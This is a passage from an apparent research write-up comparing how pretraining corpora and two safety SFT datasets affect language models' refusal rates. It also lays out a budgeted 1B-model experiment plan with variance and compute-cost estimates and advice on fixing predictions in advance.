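But when the researchers compared the same base model under the two safety sets, the correlation was only 0.558. They had predicted that it would stay above 0.811, the average for different pretraining runs on one corpus under a single recipe. Changing 13% of the SFT examples therefore altered which prompts an assistant failed on more than changing the pretraining run did. Nearly all of the drop came from one of the two sources of test prompts, and the removed training examples included data from that source. The safety data taught the tested behaviour directly, whereas the swapped instruction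 datasets had little to do with the tested biases, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The swap also changed how much results differed between the corpora. The table gives the share of test prompts that the assistants did not refuse, according to WildGuard's labels. DCLM-Baseline and Dolma are two large collections, mostly of web text.

| Pretraining corpus | Tülu 3's safety data | Other safety data |
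|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 49% | 25% |
| 25% DCLM-Baseline, 75% Dolma | 52.3% | 36.4% |
| 50% of each | 52.1% | 38.2% |

With Tülu 3's safety data, the corpora differed by about 3 points. With the other set, the two mixtures were 11 and 13 points above DCLM-Baseline. The interactions are therefore about 8 and 10 points, and they also appear in log-odds, at 0.4 and 0.5. Chang and colleagues do not calculate these interactions and did not design their study to test them. With three base models per corpus, and assuming similar noise under both safety sets, the standard error is roughly 2 to 4 points. The interactions are probably real, but both rely on the same DCLM-Baseline figures and on labels that overcount failures to refuse. If they are real, a researcher who ran only the published recipe would have found almost no difference between these corpora and missed the substantial one that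 appears with the other version.

### A plan for a small budget

A group that wants to know whether some added text changes an assistant's refusals could run the following experiment on 1B models.

1. *Starting points.* Download partly trained checkpoints of six DataDecide runs, three on DCLM-Baseline and three on a version of Dolma, each about halfway through its 100 billion tokens.
2. *Arms.* Continue each checkpoint twice for 500 million tokens, once on the new text and once on ordinary web text. Lu and colleagues used this method with a single checkpoint. It yields twelve base models, in six pairs that share almost all of their pretraining. DataDecide does not release the optimizer's internal state, so both arms have to restart it in the same way.
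3. *Recipes.* Give every base model two recipes. The safety-heavy one is the published OLMo 2 1B recipe, with safety examples making up 12.8% of its SFT data. The neutral one replaces those examples with repeats of other examples from the same mixture, so that both recipes have the same number of training steps. It also leaves out the 4% of preference pairs that reuse prompts from the removed examples.
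4. *Seeds.* Use one post-training seed in each of the 24 combinations. Then repeat all four combinations for one starting point with a second seed, to see how much the order of the examples matters.
5. *Checkpoints.* Test the twelve base models with two-option questions, and test all 28 assistants after SFT and again after DPO.

Six starting points with one seed each are better than three starting points with two seeds each. Both designs need 24 post-training runs, but the formula gives a variance of 8.5 for the first and 13.8 for the second. Knopov and Shvai point out that the spread between independent runs already includes every smaller source of noise, so the main analysis doesn't need to estimate each source separately. The researcher computes the gap within each pair and uses the spread of the six gaps to set the confidence interval.

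With Chang and colleagues' noise figures, the standard error of the average gap under one recipe would be between 1.2 and 2.0 points. The lower figure applies if shared pretraining makes the base-model peculiarities cancel within each pair, and the upper if they do not cancel at all. The experiment would have a good chance of detecting a gap of about 4 to 7 points and an interaction of about 6 to 10. It could detect an effect as large as the 8 points of protection that Lu and colleagues found and show whether a recipe removes most of a large effect, but it would miss a 2-point difference. These estimates are based on complete pretraining runs and one refusal test, and half-trained models may be noisier.

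Chang and colleagues' published computing times give an approximate cost.

| Item | Number | H200-hours each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million tokens of extra pretraining | 12 | 3.7 | 45 |
| SFT and DPO | 28 | 29.9 | 837 |
| Generating and labelling answers | 56 | 1.9 | 105 |
| Failed jobs and checks (10%) | – | – | 99 |
| Total | – | – | about 1,090 |

At the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assumed for an older processor, this comes to about $2,200, though an H200 usually costs more to rent. The plan depends on the shared starting points, because pretraining all twelve base models from scratch would add nearly 9,000 hours.

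Using less post-training data could shrink the budget. Djuhera and colleagues ran their trials on 10% samples of Tülu 3 and SmolTalk, about 100,000 examples each, that kept the same mix of categories. They report that this preserves performance trends, though their benchmarks don't include refusals. With a sample of that size and 60,000 preference pairs, each post-training run would take roughly 4 hours and the whole plan about 280. The result would apply to a lighter recipe, which may leave more of the pretraining difference in place. Cutting the number of starting points would be worse, because the remaining runs would be too few to tell whether a gap was larger than chance.

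Replacing the neutral recipe with SmolTalk would instead test whether the effect survives a recipe that another group might plausibly use. But SmolTalk differs from Tülu 3 in much more than its safety data, so the cause of any change in the gap would be unclear.

Before training anything, the researchers should name one main test, predict the direction of the gap after each stage, and write down how they will interpret each possible outcome. They should also set a margin for "no difference" (5 points would be realistic here), state how large an interaction must be before they call the effect recipe-dependent, and decide which failed checks would stop the experiment. Otherwise, with two recipes, three stages and several tests, they could easily find one combination that supports whatever they hoped to show.

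Chang and colleagues fixed their predictions in this way, and several were wrong. They expected the corpus to affect which prompts an assistant fails on at least as much as the pretraining seed does, but the seed had the larger effect. They expected more failures to refuse with the second safety set, but the rate on the main corpus fell by half. Changing the safety data also disrupted the similarity between assistants from the same base model, so they limited their claim to assistants that share the same safety data, as a rule they had written in advance required.
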